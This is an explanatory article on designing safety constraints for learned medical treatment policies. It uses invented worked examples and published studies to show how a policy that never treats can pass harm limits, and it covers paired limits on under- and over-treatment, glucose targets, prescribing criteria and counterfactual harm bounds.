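# Balancing safety constraints against clinical usefulness in learned treatment policies

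## Why a policy that never treats can pass a safety test

A learned treatment policy is a rule that researchers estimate from past cases, often thousands of them, to recommend whether, when and how much to treat. It bases each recommendation on what clinicians know about the patient, and may make one recommendation or several over the course of an illness. A guideline such as "start the drug in anyone whose ten-year risk is above 10%" is also a treatment policy, but a committee wrote it, and a learned policy can use far more facts about each patient. Researchers have produced learned policies for fluid doses in sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), chemotherapy, ventilator settings and insulin.

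Most treatments do some harm, so developers may add a safety constraint, which requires a chosen measure of harm to stay at or below a limit. For a drug that thins the blood, the measure might be the number of serious bleeds. A drug cannot cause bleeding in someone who never takes it, so a policy that withholds the drug from every patient easily meets the constraint. Patients whom the drug would have saved die of their illness, but the measure does not include their deaths.

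### States, actions, rewards and costs

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns, usually by trial and error, to make a series of decisions that leads to good long-term results. A study of sepsis treatment illustrates the terms. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used records of 18,923 intensive-care stays, divided into four-hour steps covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

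The state describes the patient at one step, here with 13 measurements that change over time. The action is what the clinician does next, here choosing doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The patient's next state depends on both the action and the illness. The reward is a number assigned at each step, and it is higher when the patient is doing well. Yan and colleagues used the inverse of the SOFA score, a standard scale of organ failure, so the reward is low when organs are failing. The cost is a second number, which might count adverse events or hours in a dangerous condition, and the safety constraint applies to its total.

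The choice of reward matters a good deal. For example, rewarding short stays can favour discharging patients too early, as Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Death is a less disputable outcome, but it occurs late and rarely, so a learning program gets little feedback from it. That is one reason to use a running score such as SOFA.

The constrained decision problem is to find the policy with the highest value among those whose expected cost is at or below the limit. A policy's value is the average outcome expected if clinicians followed it for every patient. When decisions repeat, value is the expected sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less, and the problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

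A developer could penalise each bleed by subtracting from the reward, instead of limiting harm separately. Zhao objects to treating medicine's absolute prohibitions this way, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh even a large penalty. A separate limit on expected harm prevents that trade, at least on average, but still permits the occasional disaster. Zhao therefore suggests that rare but severe harms may need a block on particular actions and a clinician with authority to overrule the policy.

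### Why the policies come from records

Researchers cannot let a program learn sepsis care by trial and error on patients, because exploring potentially harmful actions would expose them to risks that only a formal trial could justify (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*). They therefore use offline reinforcement learning (RL), which learns entirely from records of past care. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind, published between 2016 and 2026, and found that 45 had evaluated their policies only on historical data, two had used a simulator and three had run a prospective trial in people.

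Randomised trials are another possible source of data, and a cleaner one. Most earlier work on limiting adverse events relied on them, according to *Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026). But trials are typically too small to show which of many kinds of patient benefit, and a treatment policy has to get this right.

Patient records show the outcome of the treatment a clinician chose, but not what would have happened under the alternative. If a policy withholds a drug from a patient who received it, that patient's outcome without the drug has to be estimated. Estimating a policy's value from records of patients treated under a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. The estimate can be wrong in a predictable direction because sicker patients get different treatment, for reasons that, as Zhao notes, the record captures only in part. A drug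 that doctors reserve for the sickest patients can then look useless or even harmful in the data, and a policy trained on those data can learn to withhold it.

### The problem for a single decision

The mathematics is easiest to see when there is one decision per patient: treat or do not. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues set it out as follows. Let X be a patient's characteristics, and let π(X) be the probability, between 0 and 1, with which policy π treats a patient of that kind. Let μ(1, X) be the average outcome of such patients with treatment and μ(0, X) their average outcome without it, on a scale where higher is better. The value of the policy is

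V(π) = E[ π(X) · μ(1, X) + (1 − π(X)) · μ(0, X) ],

where E stands for the average over the population. In words: for each kind of patient, weight the two average outcomes by how often the policy treats and how often it does not, then average over everyone. If nothing else mattered, the best policy would treat every patient for whom μ(1, X) exceeds μ(0, X), by however little.

Now the constraint. Let Δν(X) be the amount by which treatment raises the probability of the adverse event in patients of kind X, and let α be the limit. The policy must satisfy

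E[ π(X) · Δν(X) ] ≤ α.

Setting π(X) to zero for every patient makes the left side of the constraint zero. The limit α is never negative, so the no-treatment policy passes for any drug, disease or population. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues point this out because it guarantees that at least one policy meets the constraint, so the problem always has a solution. If none of the policies their method generates stays within the limit, they say that one cannot do better than to recommend never treating.

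### An invented population of 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have a dangerous illness, and a drug lowers the risk of death but causes serious bleeding in 5% of those who take it. Nobody bleeds without the drug, and the death rates include fatal bleeds. The patients fall into three groups.

| Risk group | Patients | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths prevented per serious bleed |
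|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) | 3 |
| Middle | 300 | 45 (15%) | 30 (10%) | 1 |
| Low | 500 | 15 (3%) | 12.5 (2.5%) | 0.1 |

The hospital sets a limit of 20 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients, so α is 0.02. It might consider the four policies below. All the figures are expected numbers, so some include half a patient.

| Policy | Patients treated | Serious bleeds | Deaths | Within the limit? |
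|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 140 | Yes |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 92.5 | No |
| Treat the high-risk group | 200 | 10 | 110 | Yes |
| Treat 200 low-risk patients | 200 | 10 | 139 | Yes |

The formulas give the same results. If the outcome is survival, treating the high-risk group has a value of 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.89, so 89% of the invented patients live. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, half the limit. Treating no one has a value of 0.86 and a cost of zero.

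Three of the four policies pass the safety constraint, but deaths under them range from 110 to 140, so passing does not show that a policy is useful. Ranking the policies on bleeding alone would even favour the wrong one, because the policy with the most deaths has the best bleeding score in the table, while the policy with the fewest deaths fails the constraint.

Adding a check on the treatment rate, the share of patients whom the policy treats, would expose the no-treatment policy but little else, because the rate doesn't depend on which patients get the drug. Treating the high-risk group and treating 200 low-risk patients both give a treatment rate of 20% and cause 10 bleeds, but the first prevents 30 deaths and the second prevents one. A hospital that saw only the bleeds and the treatment rate could not tell these two policies apart.

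A policy can also treat almost no one and still formally count as one that treats. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, study a different constraint, a limit on the probability that the policy treats a patient who would have done better untreated. They observe that a policy can meet this limit trivially by treating each patient at random, with a probability equal to the limit. Only treated patients can be harmed in this way, so the probability of harm cannot exceed the share treated. With a limit of 2%, the policy treats 20 of the invented 1,000 patients. One of them bleeds, and expected deaths fall from 140 to 139.05. Jin and Egami reject such a rule because it does patients so little good, even though it satisfies the constraint.

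This does not make the constrained problem a bad one. Someone who knew the invented population exactly and solved the problem exactly would never choose the no-treatment policy. The limit of 20 bleeds allows 400 patients to be treated, and the best policy treats all 200 at high risk and 200 of the 300 at middle risk, which reduces deaths to 100. The solution treats these patients because the objective is to maximise value, and the constraint only limits how many can be treated.

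A policy that never treats becomes a problem when the maximising goes badly, or when people judge the finished policy by the constraint alone. Developers have only estimates of the death rates, and underestimating the drug's benefit weakens the incentive to treat. If the limit were zero bleeds, only the no-treatment policy would pass. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use Lagrangian training, which puts an adjustable weight on the constraint, and as that weight rises, the solution moves towards never treating. In work on general methods for safe RL, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) say in *SB-TRPO* that under a strict requirement of zero cost, existing methods either break the requirement or meet it with extremely low task performance. This is evidence about algorithms, and the simulated tasks they use are very different from a hospital ward, but it suggests that optimisers do reach solutions that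 do little.

### When withholding treatment is right

It would be a mistake to conclude that every untreated patient is a failure of the policy. Good clinicians withhold treatment all the time.

The simplest reason is that the treatment offers no net benefit. In the invented low-risk group, the drug prevents one death for every ten serious bleeds it causes. Someone who thinks ten serious bleeds are worse than one death should leave the whole group untreated, and should also consider treating 200 low-risk patients worse than treating no one. In the high-risk group, the drug prevents three deaths for each bleed, so withholding it would be justified only if one bleed were worse than three deaths. In the middle group, the drug breaks even only if a bleed is as bad as a death. The constraint doesn't reflect these judgements, since it gives a bleed the same weight in all three groups and gives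 a death no weight.

Patients with the capacity to decide may also refuse any medical intervention, even if they are not terminally ill and refusal is likely to lead to death, according to the American Medical Association (AMA) in *Withholding or withdrawing life sustaining treatment*. If a patient lacks that capacity, a surrogate may refuse for them. The AMA sees no ethical difference between never starting a treatment and stopping it later, so the same reasoning covers a policy that ends treatment early.

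For some patients, prolonging life is no longer the aim. In its guidance *Treatment and care towards the end of life*, the General Medical Council (GMC) asks UK doctors to weigh a treatment's benefits against its burdens and risks for the particular patient. In a patient's last days, when care is turning towards relieving symptoms, a burdensome treatment may not be in their interests even if it might prolong life.

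Withholding treatment is unjustified when the patient would gain on balance, wants the treatment, and has goals that it serves. If all 200 high-risk patients in the invented population meet that description, the no-treatment policy unjustifiably withholds the drug from all of them, and 30 more die than would have died with it. A policy can distinguish justified from unjustified withholding only if its state includes the relevant facts. If the records leave out refusals and goals of care, a policy may recommend aggressive treatment for a dying patient who has declined it, and an audit may list the same patient as one the clinicians failed to treat.

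### When withholding does not satisfy the constraint

The no-treatment policy passes easily because, in the invented example, only the drug can cause bleeding. Some other constraints count a dangerous state of the body, whatever caused it. For sepsis, Yan and colleagues set minimums of 92% for oxygen saturation and 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour for urine output. If a patient's kidneys are failing for lack of treatment, each hour of low urine output counts towards the limit, so a policy that withholds treatment can exceed it.

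Such a constraint can even serve the same goal as the reward. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, a 2026 paper on sepsis treatment, describes a constraint on lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The constrained policies did better on reward-related outcomes than the unconstrained ones. The paper attributes this to the lactate limit, which it says kept the policies away from treatments that bring short-term gains but leave the patient unstable at the end. The comparison covers one setting and is based on repeated runs of the trained policies, not on a trial in patients.

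The constraint of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues subtracts the adverse events that would have happened without treatment. A policy that never treats therefore scores exactly zero, because the formula compares it with itself. This is true even when the adverse event is a bodily state such as low urine output, however many patients' kidneys fail. Only a limit on total adverse events, with nothing subtracted, can catch the harm of leaving a patient untreated.

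## Writing safety constraints that also count the harm of not treating

A developer can check a safety constraint before training by calculating the expected cost of a policy that never treats and comparing it with the constraint's limit. If that policy stays within the limit, the constraint doesn't protect patients from having treatment withheld, and the developer needs another safeguard. Whether the no-treatment policy passes depends mostly on which harms the cost includes.

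| What the cost counts | Does the no-treatment policy pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug events | Always | Nobody takes the drug |
| Doses above a maximum | Always | Every dose is zero |
| Abrupt dose changes | Yes, unless patients are already on the drug | A dose that stays at zero never jumps |
| Guideline violations | Depends on the guideline | It passes a list of treatments to avoid and fails a list of treatments to give |
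| Time in a dangerous bodily state | Often not | Untreated illness can cause the state |

### Costs that withholding treatment keeps low

Constraints on adverse drug events and maximum doses are the clear cases. A limit on abrupt dose changes is less obvious because it seems to govern how clinicians give a drug rather than whether they give it.

A sudden large change in vasopressor dose can send blood pressure too high or too low, or disturb the heart's rhythm. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied a limit on such changes. They trained a policy by an existing method and looked for jumps of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute between one step and the next, the distance from no drug to the middle of the highest dose band. Clinicians had made a jump of that size for 57 of the 2,160 test patients (2.6%), while the learned policy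 would have done so for 756 patients (35%).

Jia and colleagues then added the latest dose change to the patient's state and penalised the largest jumps during training. The number of patients with such a jump fell to 170 (7.87%). But the retrained policy also gave vasopressors less often, 24% of the time instead of 38%, and its estimated value fell from 10.9 to 8.07. The clinicians gave vasopressors 15% of the time, with an estimated value of 7.16. So the policy may have become safer partly by changing doses more gently and partly by not starting the drug, and the published figures don't separate the two. The drop in vasopressor use could be an improvement, since clinicians used them even less. Counting jumps can't show whether it was, because a patient who never receives the drug can't have a jump.

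The constraint penalises withholding the drug only when the patient is already on a high dose, because stopping at the next step is then a large change in dose. A policy that never starts the drug avoids the penalty.

Costs that count time in a dangerous state are better, as the minimums for oxygen saturation and urine output in the previous section showed, but the limit still has to be tight enough to exclude the no-treatment policy. If untreated patients would spend 10% of their hours with low oxygen and the limit is 15%, that policy passes. Checking a constraint of this kind therefore requires an estimate of how untreated patients fare, which is harder to get than their rate of drug side effects, which is zero.

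### What the limit is a percentage of

"No more than 2% of patients may have a serious bleed" can mean two very different things. In the invented population of 1,000 patients, the drug causes a serious bleed in 5% of those who take it, whatever their risk group. If the 2% refers to all patients, the limit is 20 bleeds, and the hospital can treat 400 people. If it refers to treated patients, the constraint becomes

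E[ π(X) · Δν(X) ] / E[ π(X) ] ≤ 0.02,

where π(X) is again the probability of treating a patient of kind X and Δν(X) is the rise in bleeding risk that treatment causes. The left side is 0.05 for any choice of patients, so the hospital can treat nobody. With a limit of 5% it could treat everybody. Either way, the limit can't steer the hospital towards the high-risk group, because every choice of patients gives the same 0.05.

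Real patients differ in their risk of bleeding, so a limit on bleeding among treated patients would rarely mean treating everyone or no one. But it would favour patients who are unlikely to bleed, and they may not be the ones who gain most from the drug.

A weakness of counting all patients is that the limit depends on whom the developer includes. Suppose someone adds to the invented population 1,000 healthy people who would never be offered the drug. The 2% limit now allows 40 bleeds, enough to treat 800 of the original 1,000 patients, although nothing about those patients has changed. The population should include only people for whom the treatment decision arises.

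Omissions are best measured as a share of the patients who need treatment, because a share of the whole population can hide a policy's failure to treat them. A policy that treats 200 low-risk patients in the invented population misses all 200 at high risk, which is 100% of the high-risk group but only 20% of everyone.

### Three ways to require treatment

The most direct remedy is to pair the limit on over-treatment with a limit on under-treatment. Let N(X) be 1 for patients who should receive treatment by some stated standard, and 0 for everyone else. The policy must satisfy both

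E[ π(X) · Δν(X) ] ≤ α and E[ (1 − π(X)) · N(X) ] / E[ N(X) ] ≤ β.

The left side of the second condition is the missed-treatment rate. Among patients who should be treated, it is the share the policy leaves untreated. The no-treatment policy has a rate of 100%, so any β below 100% rules it out.

Another remedy is a minimum-benefit requirement. With μ(1, X) and μ(0, X) as the average outcomes with and without treatment, it takes the form

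E[ π(X) · (μ(1, X) − μ(0, X)) ] ≥ b.

The left side is the policy's value minus the value of treating no one. It is zero for the no-treatment policy, so that policy violates the constraint for any b above zero.

A developer can also make treatment mandatory in defined states by requiring π(x) = 1 for every x in a set M. When decisions repeat, the rule applies at each step. The rule needs no estimate of benefit, because anyone can check whether the policy treats the patients in M.

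The invented population shows how the first two remedies differ. Suppose the hospital allows at most 20 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients and wants to miss no more than 10% of the high-risk group and prevent at least 20 deaths.

| Policy | Serious bleeds (at most 20) | High-risk patients missed (at most 10%) | Deaths prevented (at least 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Treat 200 low-risk patients | 10 | 100% | 1 |
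| Treat 100 high-risk and 300 middle-risk patients | 20 | 50% | 30 |
| Treat 200 high-risk patients | 10 | 0% | 30 |
| Treat everyone | 50 | 0% | 47.5 |

Both remedies rule out the no-treatment policy and the policy of treating 200 low-risk patients, which a minimum treatment rate would have allowed. They differ on the policy in the middle row, which prevents 30 deaths, well above the minimum, but leaves half of the high-risk group untreated. A policy can meet a minimum average benefit while neglecting one group if it does enough good for other patients.

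The missed-treatment limit has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to define who should be treated. If that definition is wrong, the policy has to reproduce the mistake. The limit also needs exceptions for patients who have refused the drug or whose goals it doesn't serve, or it will push the policy to treat them. Mandatory treatment needs these exceptions even more, since it leaves the policy no alternative. A minimum-benefit requirement avoids specifying which patients to treat, but it relies on estimates of benefit, which are the estimates most likely to be wrong when clinicians reserve a drug for the sickest patients.

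A minimum value requirement is useful for rejecting a policy that was trained to maximise value but whose training went badly. If the training succeeds, the requirement changes nothing, because the best policy already meets it.

All three remedies also remove the guarantee that a solution exists, because once some patients must be treated, there may be no policy that meets every condition. With a limit of 5 bleeds in the invented population, the hospital could treat only 100 patients and would miss at least half of the high-risk group, so it could not also keep missed treatment below 10%. This can be an advantage, because the hospital then has to openly resolve a conflict that already existed between limiting bleeds and limiting missed treatment.

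### Two-sided targets for glucose and for prescribing

Diabetes care already sets both a lower and an upper limit on blood glucose. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures and death, while too little leaves it high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years. In type 1 diabetes, going without insulin altogether is fatal. A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor under the skin, takes a reading every few minutes, so clinicians can calculate the share of the day a patient spends below, within and above the limits.

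Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, set out the targets of an international consensus panel, which the American Diabetes Association has adopted in its standards of care. For most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes they are:

| Glucose level | Target share of the day | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) | Under 1% | 15 minutes |
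| Below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) | Under 4% | 1 hour |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L) | Over 70% | 17 hours |
| Above 180 mg/dL (10.0 mmol/L) | Under 25% | 6 hours |
| Above 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L) | Under 5% | 1 hour 10 minutes |

A policy that gives no insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes meets both limits on low glucose, because the patient's glucose climbs and stays high, spending almost no time below 70 mg/dL. But the policy misses the target for time in range by a wide margin.

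Using the two targets together also separates less extreme policies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient's glucose is below 70 for 1% of the day and in range for 45% under a cautious policy, compared with 9% and 80% under an aggressive one. The cautious policy would rank best on low glucose alone, even though it misses the target for time in range. Ranking by time in range alone would favor the aggressive policy, which misses the target for low glucose. A policy with 3% below range and 74% in range meets both targets, and the remaining 23% above range is also within its limit.

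The shares of the day spent below, in and above range add up to 100%, so a patient who is below range for under 4% of the day and above it for under 25% is in range for more than 71%. Upper limits on both kinds of error therefore also set a minimum for time in range. This helps developers because many training methods accept constraints only as upper limits.

For older and high-risk patients, in whom low glucose is especially dangerous, the panel tightened the limit on time below 70 mg/dL from 4% to 1% and relaxed the target for time in range from 70% to 50%. Tightening the limit without relaxing the target would have required better glucose control with less room for error. Trials of automated insulin delivery commonly report both measures.

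Prescribing for older people has a similar pair of criteria lists. STOPP (Screening Tool of Older Persons' Prescriptions) covers drugs that are probably doing more harm than good, and START (Screening Tool to Alert to Right Treatment) covers drugs that a patient should probably be taking but isn't. The third version, which O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues published in 2023, has 133 STOPP and 57 START criteria.

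Drugs that prevent blood clots appear on both lists. STOPP flags them in patients with a significant risk of bleeding, and START flags their absence in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. A policy that prescribed nothing would violate no STOPP criteria but every START criterion that applied to its patients. Developers who turn guidelines into a penalty therefore need to include both kinds of rule and report them separately. STOPP has more than twice as many criteria as START, so a single total could easily reward a policy for prescribing less.

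### The AI Clinician's four hazards

Researchers have tried something close to paired limits on the AI Clinician, a learned policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Its developers had trained it to maximise survival at 90 days. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used expert opinion and earlier literature to define four hazardous decisions, two of them under-treatment, and then counted these decisions at 984,269 points in a set of intensive-care records.

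In the table, blood pressure is mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Share in which clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: under-treatment | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
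| B: over-treatment | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: under-treatment | Blood pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| D: over-treatment | Blood pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

If the list had contained only hazards B and D, a policy that never treated would have scored perfectly. With A included, that policy would make at least 29,089 hazardous decisions on these records, one for each time blood pressure fell below 55. The clinicians made 21,489 across all four hazards, so a limit set at their level would exclude the no-treatment policy. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because blood pressure would fall more often in untreated patients.

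The original AI Clinician recommended a hazardous decision 20,079 times, about 6% less often than the clinicians. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, a value they found by trial and error to be necessary and sufficient to change the policy. The retrained version recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues think these doses may serve to correct untreated low blood pressure, in which case the penalty made the policy safer by making it recommend treatment more often.

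The gain is modest. A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it, and the retrained policy still chose a hazardous option at 1.9% of all decision points. Such an overall percentage can hide how often a hazard occurs when it is possible. For hazard C, clinicians withheld fluid in 356 cases, which is 0.04% of all decisions but more than half of the occasions on which the hazard could occur. The original policy did not differ significantly from the clinicians on this hazard.

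The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, against 0 for the clinicians. The two policy scores come from different reward functions, and only the one used after retraining subtracts points for hazardous decisions, so the score would be expected to fall even if survival stayed the same. Festor and colleagues interpret the drop as a small sacrifice for safety, but the comparison can't show how many deaths, if any, the constraint would cause or prevent.

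The labels may also be wrong. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients whose organs were working fairly well, perhaps because they judged that those patients could tolerate it. Experts don't agree on a threshold for low blood pressure, and central venous pressure is a poor measure of fluid. Some of the 15,630 decisions counted under hazard A may therefore have been good ones, and a policy penalised for copying them could over-treat patients.

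### What can go wrong with a single marker

A bodily marker avoids the need to label decisions. Lactate, a sign of oxygen shortage, is a popular choice in sepsis, and an untreated patient can breach a lactate limit as easily as a badly treated one. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, include it in a set of simulated patients that they built from intensive-care records for comparing learning methods. Their safety cost at each moment is

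c = 1[vasopressor dose at or above a maximum] + 1[lactate at or above 4.0 mmol/L] + 1[oxygen saturation at or below 88%],

where each term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Withholding vasopressors guarantees a zero only for the first term. Whether the policy passes then depends on how lactate and oxygen respond.

The simulator's equations make vasopressors raise lactate, on the reasoning that the drugs can reduce blood flow to tissues. Doctors give vasopressors mainly to raise blood pressure, which is not among the six variables that describe the sepsis patient. The reward also falls as the vasopressor dose rises, through both the organ-failure score and a separate penalty. A policy can therefore improve several of its scores by giving less of the drug. A neural network adjusts the equations to each patient's records and may offset some of this effect. But a lactate limit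 in this simulator may still encourage policies to withhold vasopressors, even though it appears to prevent that.

Lactate is also ambiguous at the bedside. Adrenaline, which doctors sometimes use as a vasopressor, can raise lactate without any shortage of oxygen, and a failing liver clears it slowly. A policy whose only safety measure is lactate could learn to avoid adrenaline in a patient who needs it.

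The level of the limit matters too. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* uses a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L in its simulation of one representative sepsis patient. The paper acknowledges that this is permissive, since doctors consider anything above 2 abnormal and mortality is significantly higher above 4. One of its policies counted as safe in 100% of simulated runs even though lactate averaged 6.23. By ordinary clinical standards, the patient was in serious danger for much of the simulation.

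Another policy in the same comparison was about as safe as the first, at 99.6% of runs, and had the lowest average lactate of the eight, 5.83. But its rate of appropriate intensification, where higher is better, was 15.99%, compared with 87.60% for the first policy. Their organ-failure scores were nearly equal, at 7.92 and 7.85, so there is little sign in the simulation that the difference hurt the patient. The results do show that a policy can satisfy a lactate limit almost perfectly while rarely stepping up treatment when that is appropriate by the study's own measure.

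A limit on only one side of a marker can miss over-treatment. Wang and colleagues also simulate patients with acute low blood pressure, for whom the target is 65 to 80 millimetres of mercury, but their measure of safe time counts only the lower bound. One policy kept average pressure at 69.5, inside the target, and scored 77.8% safe time. Another averaged 81.0, above the target, and scored almost the same, 76.6%. These are averages over ten simulated patients who varied widely, but the measure could not have penalised high pressure in any of them. A second limit, on time above 80, would penalise it.

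### When the outcome overlooks untreated deterioration

A constraint can also fail because the outcome the policy maximises leaves out what happens between treatments. A simulation of prostate cancer is an unusually clear example.

Continuous treatment with abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer, kills the cells that are sensitive to it and leaves resistant cells to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug once the tumour has shrunk, so that sensitive cells survive and hold back the resistant ones. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors stopped the drug when prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half its starting value, and restarted it when PSA returned to its starting value. The median time before the cancer progressed was more than double that of a comparison group on continuous treatment.

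Withholding treatment is thus part of the therapy here, and it is hard to tell a useful pause from neglect. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to decide each month whether to give the drug. They used a mathematical model of sensitive and resistant cells, fitted to the records of 32 patients, and measured the average number of months before progression, capped at 65.

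The result depended on when progression is counted. One earlier definition counts it only if the tumour grows while the patient is on the drug, so growth during a pause is not counted. Under that definition, withholding the drug whenever permitted achieved 53.79 months, the same as the policy that Xie and colleagues trained under it. The 50% rule achieved 52.60 months.

 Training had therefore brought no measurable advantage over simply withholding the drug. The definition had removed the difference between pausing well and not treating.

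Xie and colleagues therefore counted progression as soon as the tumour was 20% larger than at the start, whether or not the patient was on the drug. A policy trained under this definition achieved 50.35 months, against 29.58 for the 50% rule and 15.81 for continuous treatment. It used only slightly more of the drug than the 50% rule, treating in 30.3% of months compared with 28.7%, but alternated between treatment and pauses about twice as often. These figures come from the model in which the policy learned, so they show how much the definition matters but not how long real patients would benefit.

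The simulation also had a safety constraint that requires treatment, which Xie and colleagues call the forced-treatment rule. Every policy must give the drug at the first visit and at any later visit where PSA is at or above its starting value. This rules out the no-treatment policy, but it didn't prevent the problem with the earlier definition, because a policy could still withhold the drug whenever the rule allowed it.

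The rule depends on an accurate PSA reading. Xie and colleagues tested it with random errors of up to about 20%, close to the normal variation between two PSA tests. Suppose a tumour has grown to 1.2 times its starting size, the threshold for progression. An error at the low end of the range multiplies the reading by about 0.82, so the measured PSA is 0.98 times its starting value. The rule doesn't apply, and the patient goes without treatment for another month.

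With these errors, the learned policy fell from 50.35 months to 32.96, and the 50% rule fell from 29.58 to 16.46, barely better than continuous treatment. The 50% rule is especially sensitive to errors because it restarts the drug only when PSA has returned to its starting value, so a low reading can delay every restart. Requiring treatment from 80% of the starting value would allow for the error but shorten the pauses. Xie and colleagues instead trained a policy on readings that contained errors, which achieved 44.49 months under the same conditions. With perfect readings it achieved 45.94, about four months less than the policy trained without errors.

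They also counted the patients who did more than three months worse than they would have on continuous treatment. With accurate readings, the 50% rule harmed 28.4% of patients by this measure and the learned policy harmed 0.2%. With errors in the readings, the figures rose to 43.8% and 14.4%. Because the comparison is with continuous treatment, the measure includes harm from withholding the drug for too long.

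## Limiting harm to individual patients relative to no treatment

Xie and colleagues compared each simulated patient with the same patient on continuous treatment. Most research on harm to individuals instead compares treatment with no treatment, and counts a patient as harmed if they would have done better untreated. This is close to the usual meaning of "first, do no harm", and it captures things that a count of side effects misses. If the outcome is survival, a patient whom the drug kills counts as harmed even if nobody traces the death to the drug, and one who bleeds badly but lives only because of the drug counts as helped. But this comparison also uses no treatment as the standard of safety.

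Let Y(1) be 1 if a patient would survive with the drug and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same patient's outcome without it. The counterfactual harm rate of a policy π is the share of all patients whom it treats and who would have survived only without treatment:

H(π) = E[ π(X) · h(X) ], where h(X) = P( Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1 | X ).

Here h(X) is the share of patients with characteristics X whom the drug would kill. The no-treatment policy therefore has a harm rate of zero, however many patients die of the illness.

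### What survival rates reveal about harm

Because clinicians never see both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same patient, they can't count the patients whom the drug killed. A bigger trial measures the survival rates with and without the drug more precisely, but many different harm rates could produce the same two rates.

Of the 200 high-risk patients in the invented population, 60% survive without the drug and 75% with it. All three columns below match those figures.

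| High-risk patients who would | Drug kills nobody | Outcomes with and without the drug are unrelated | Drug kills as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive only with the drug | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Survive only without the drug | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Survive either way | 120 | 90 | 70 |
| Die either way | 50 | 20 | 0 |

The limits on h(X) follow from simple counting. Everyone whom the drug would kill survives untreated, so their share can't exceed μ(0, X), the survival rate without the drug. They all die if treated, so it can't exceed 1 − μ(1, X), the death rate with the drug. And if fewer patients survive with the drug than without it, the drug must kill at least enough of them to explain the difference. Therefore

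max{ 0, μ(0, X) − μ(1, X) } ≤ h(X) ≤ min{ μ(0, X), 1 − μ(1, X) }.

For the high-risk group, the drug kills somewhere between 0 and 25% of those who take it.

Real trials can leave the share of patients harmed just as uncertain. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) cites a trial of the sepsis drug Xigris in 1,690 patients. Mortality at 28 days was 31% in the control group and about 6 percentage points lower with the drug, so the share of patients killed by the drug could be anything from 0 to about 25%. Serious bleeding rose by only 1.5 points, so a share near 25% is hard to believe, but the survival rates don't rule it out.

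To be sure of respecting a limit, a developer has to assume the upper bound. Suppose the hospital allows the drug to kill at most 20 of the invented 1,000 patients. The upper bound in the high-risk group is 25%, so the hospital can treat only 80 of the 200 patients. That prevents 12 deaths instead of 30, so the hospital gives up 18 expected prevented deaths to guard against deaths that the drug may never cause. The upper bound in the middle-risk group is 10%, so the hospital could treat 200 of those patients instead, but this would prevent only 10 deaths.

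Better information about patients can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the tightest bounds that the characteristics recorded before treatment allow. Suppose a blood test splits the high-risk group in half. In one half, survival is 90% without the drug and 95% with it, and in the other it is 30% and 55%. The averages are still 60% and 75%, but the upper bounds on harm are 5% in the first half and 30% in the second, or 17.5% overall. Under the same limit, the hospital could treat all 100 patients in the first half and 50 in the second, preventing 17.5 deaths.

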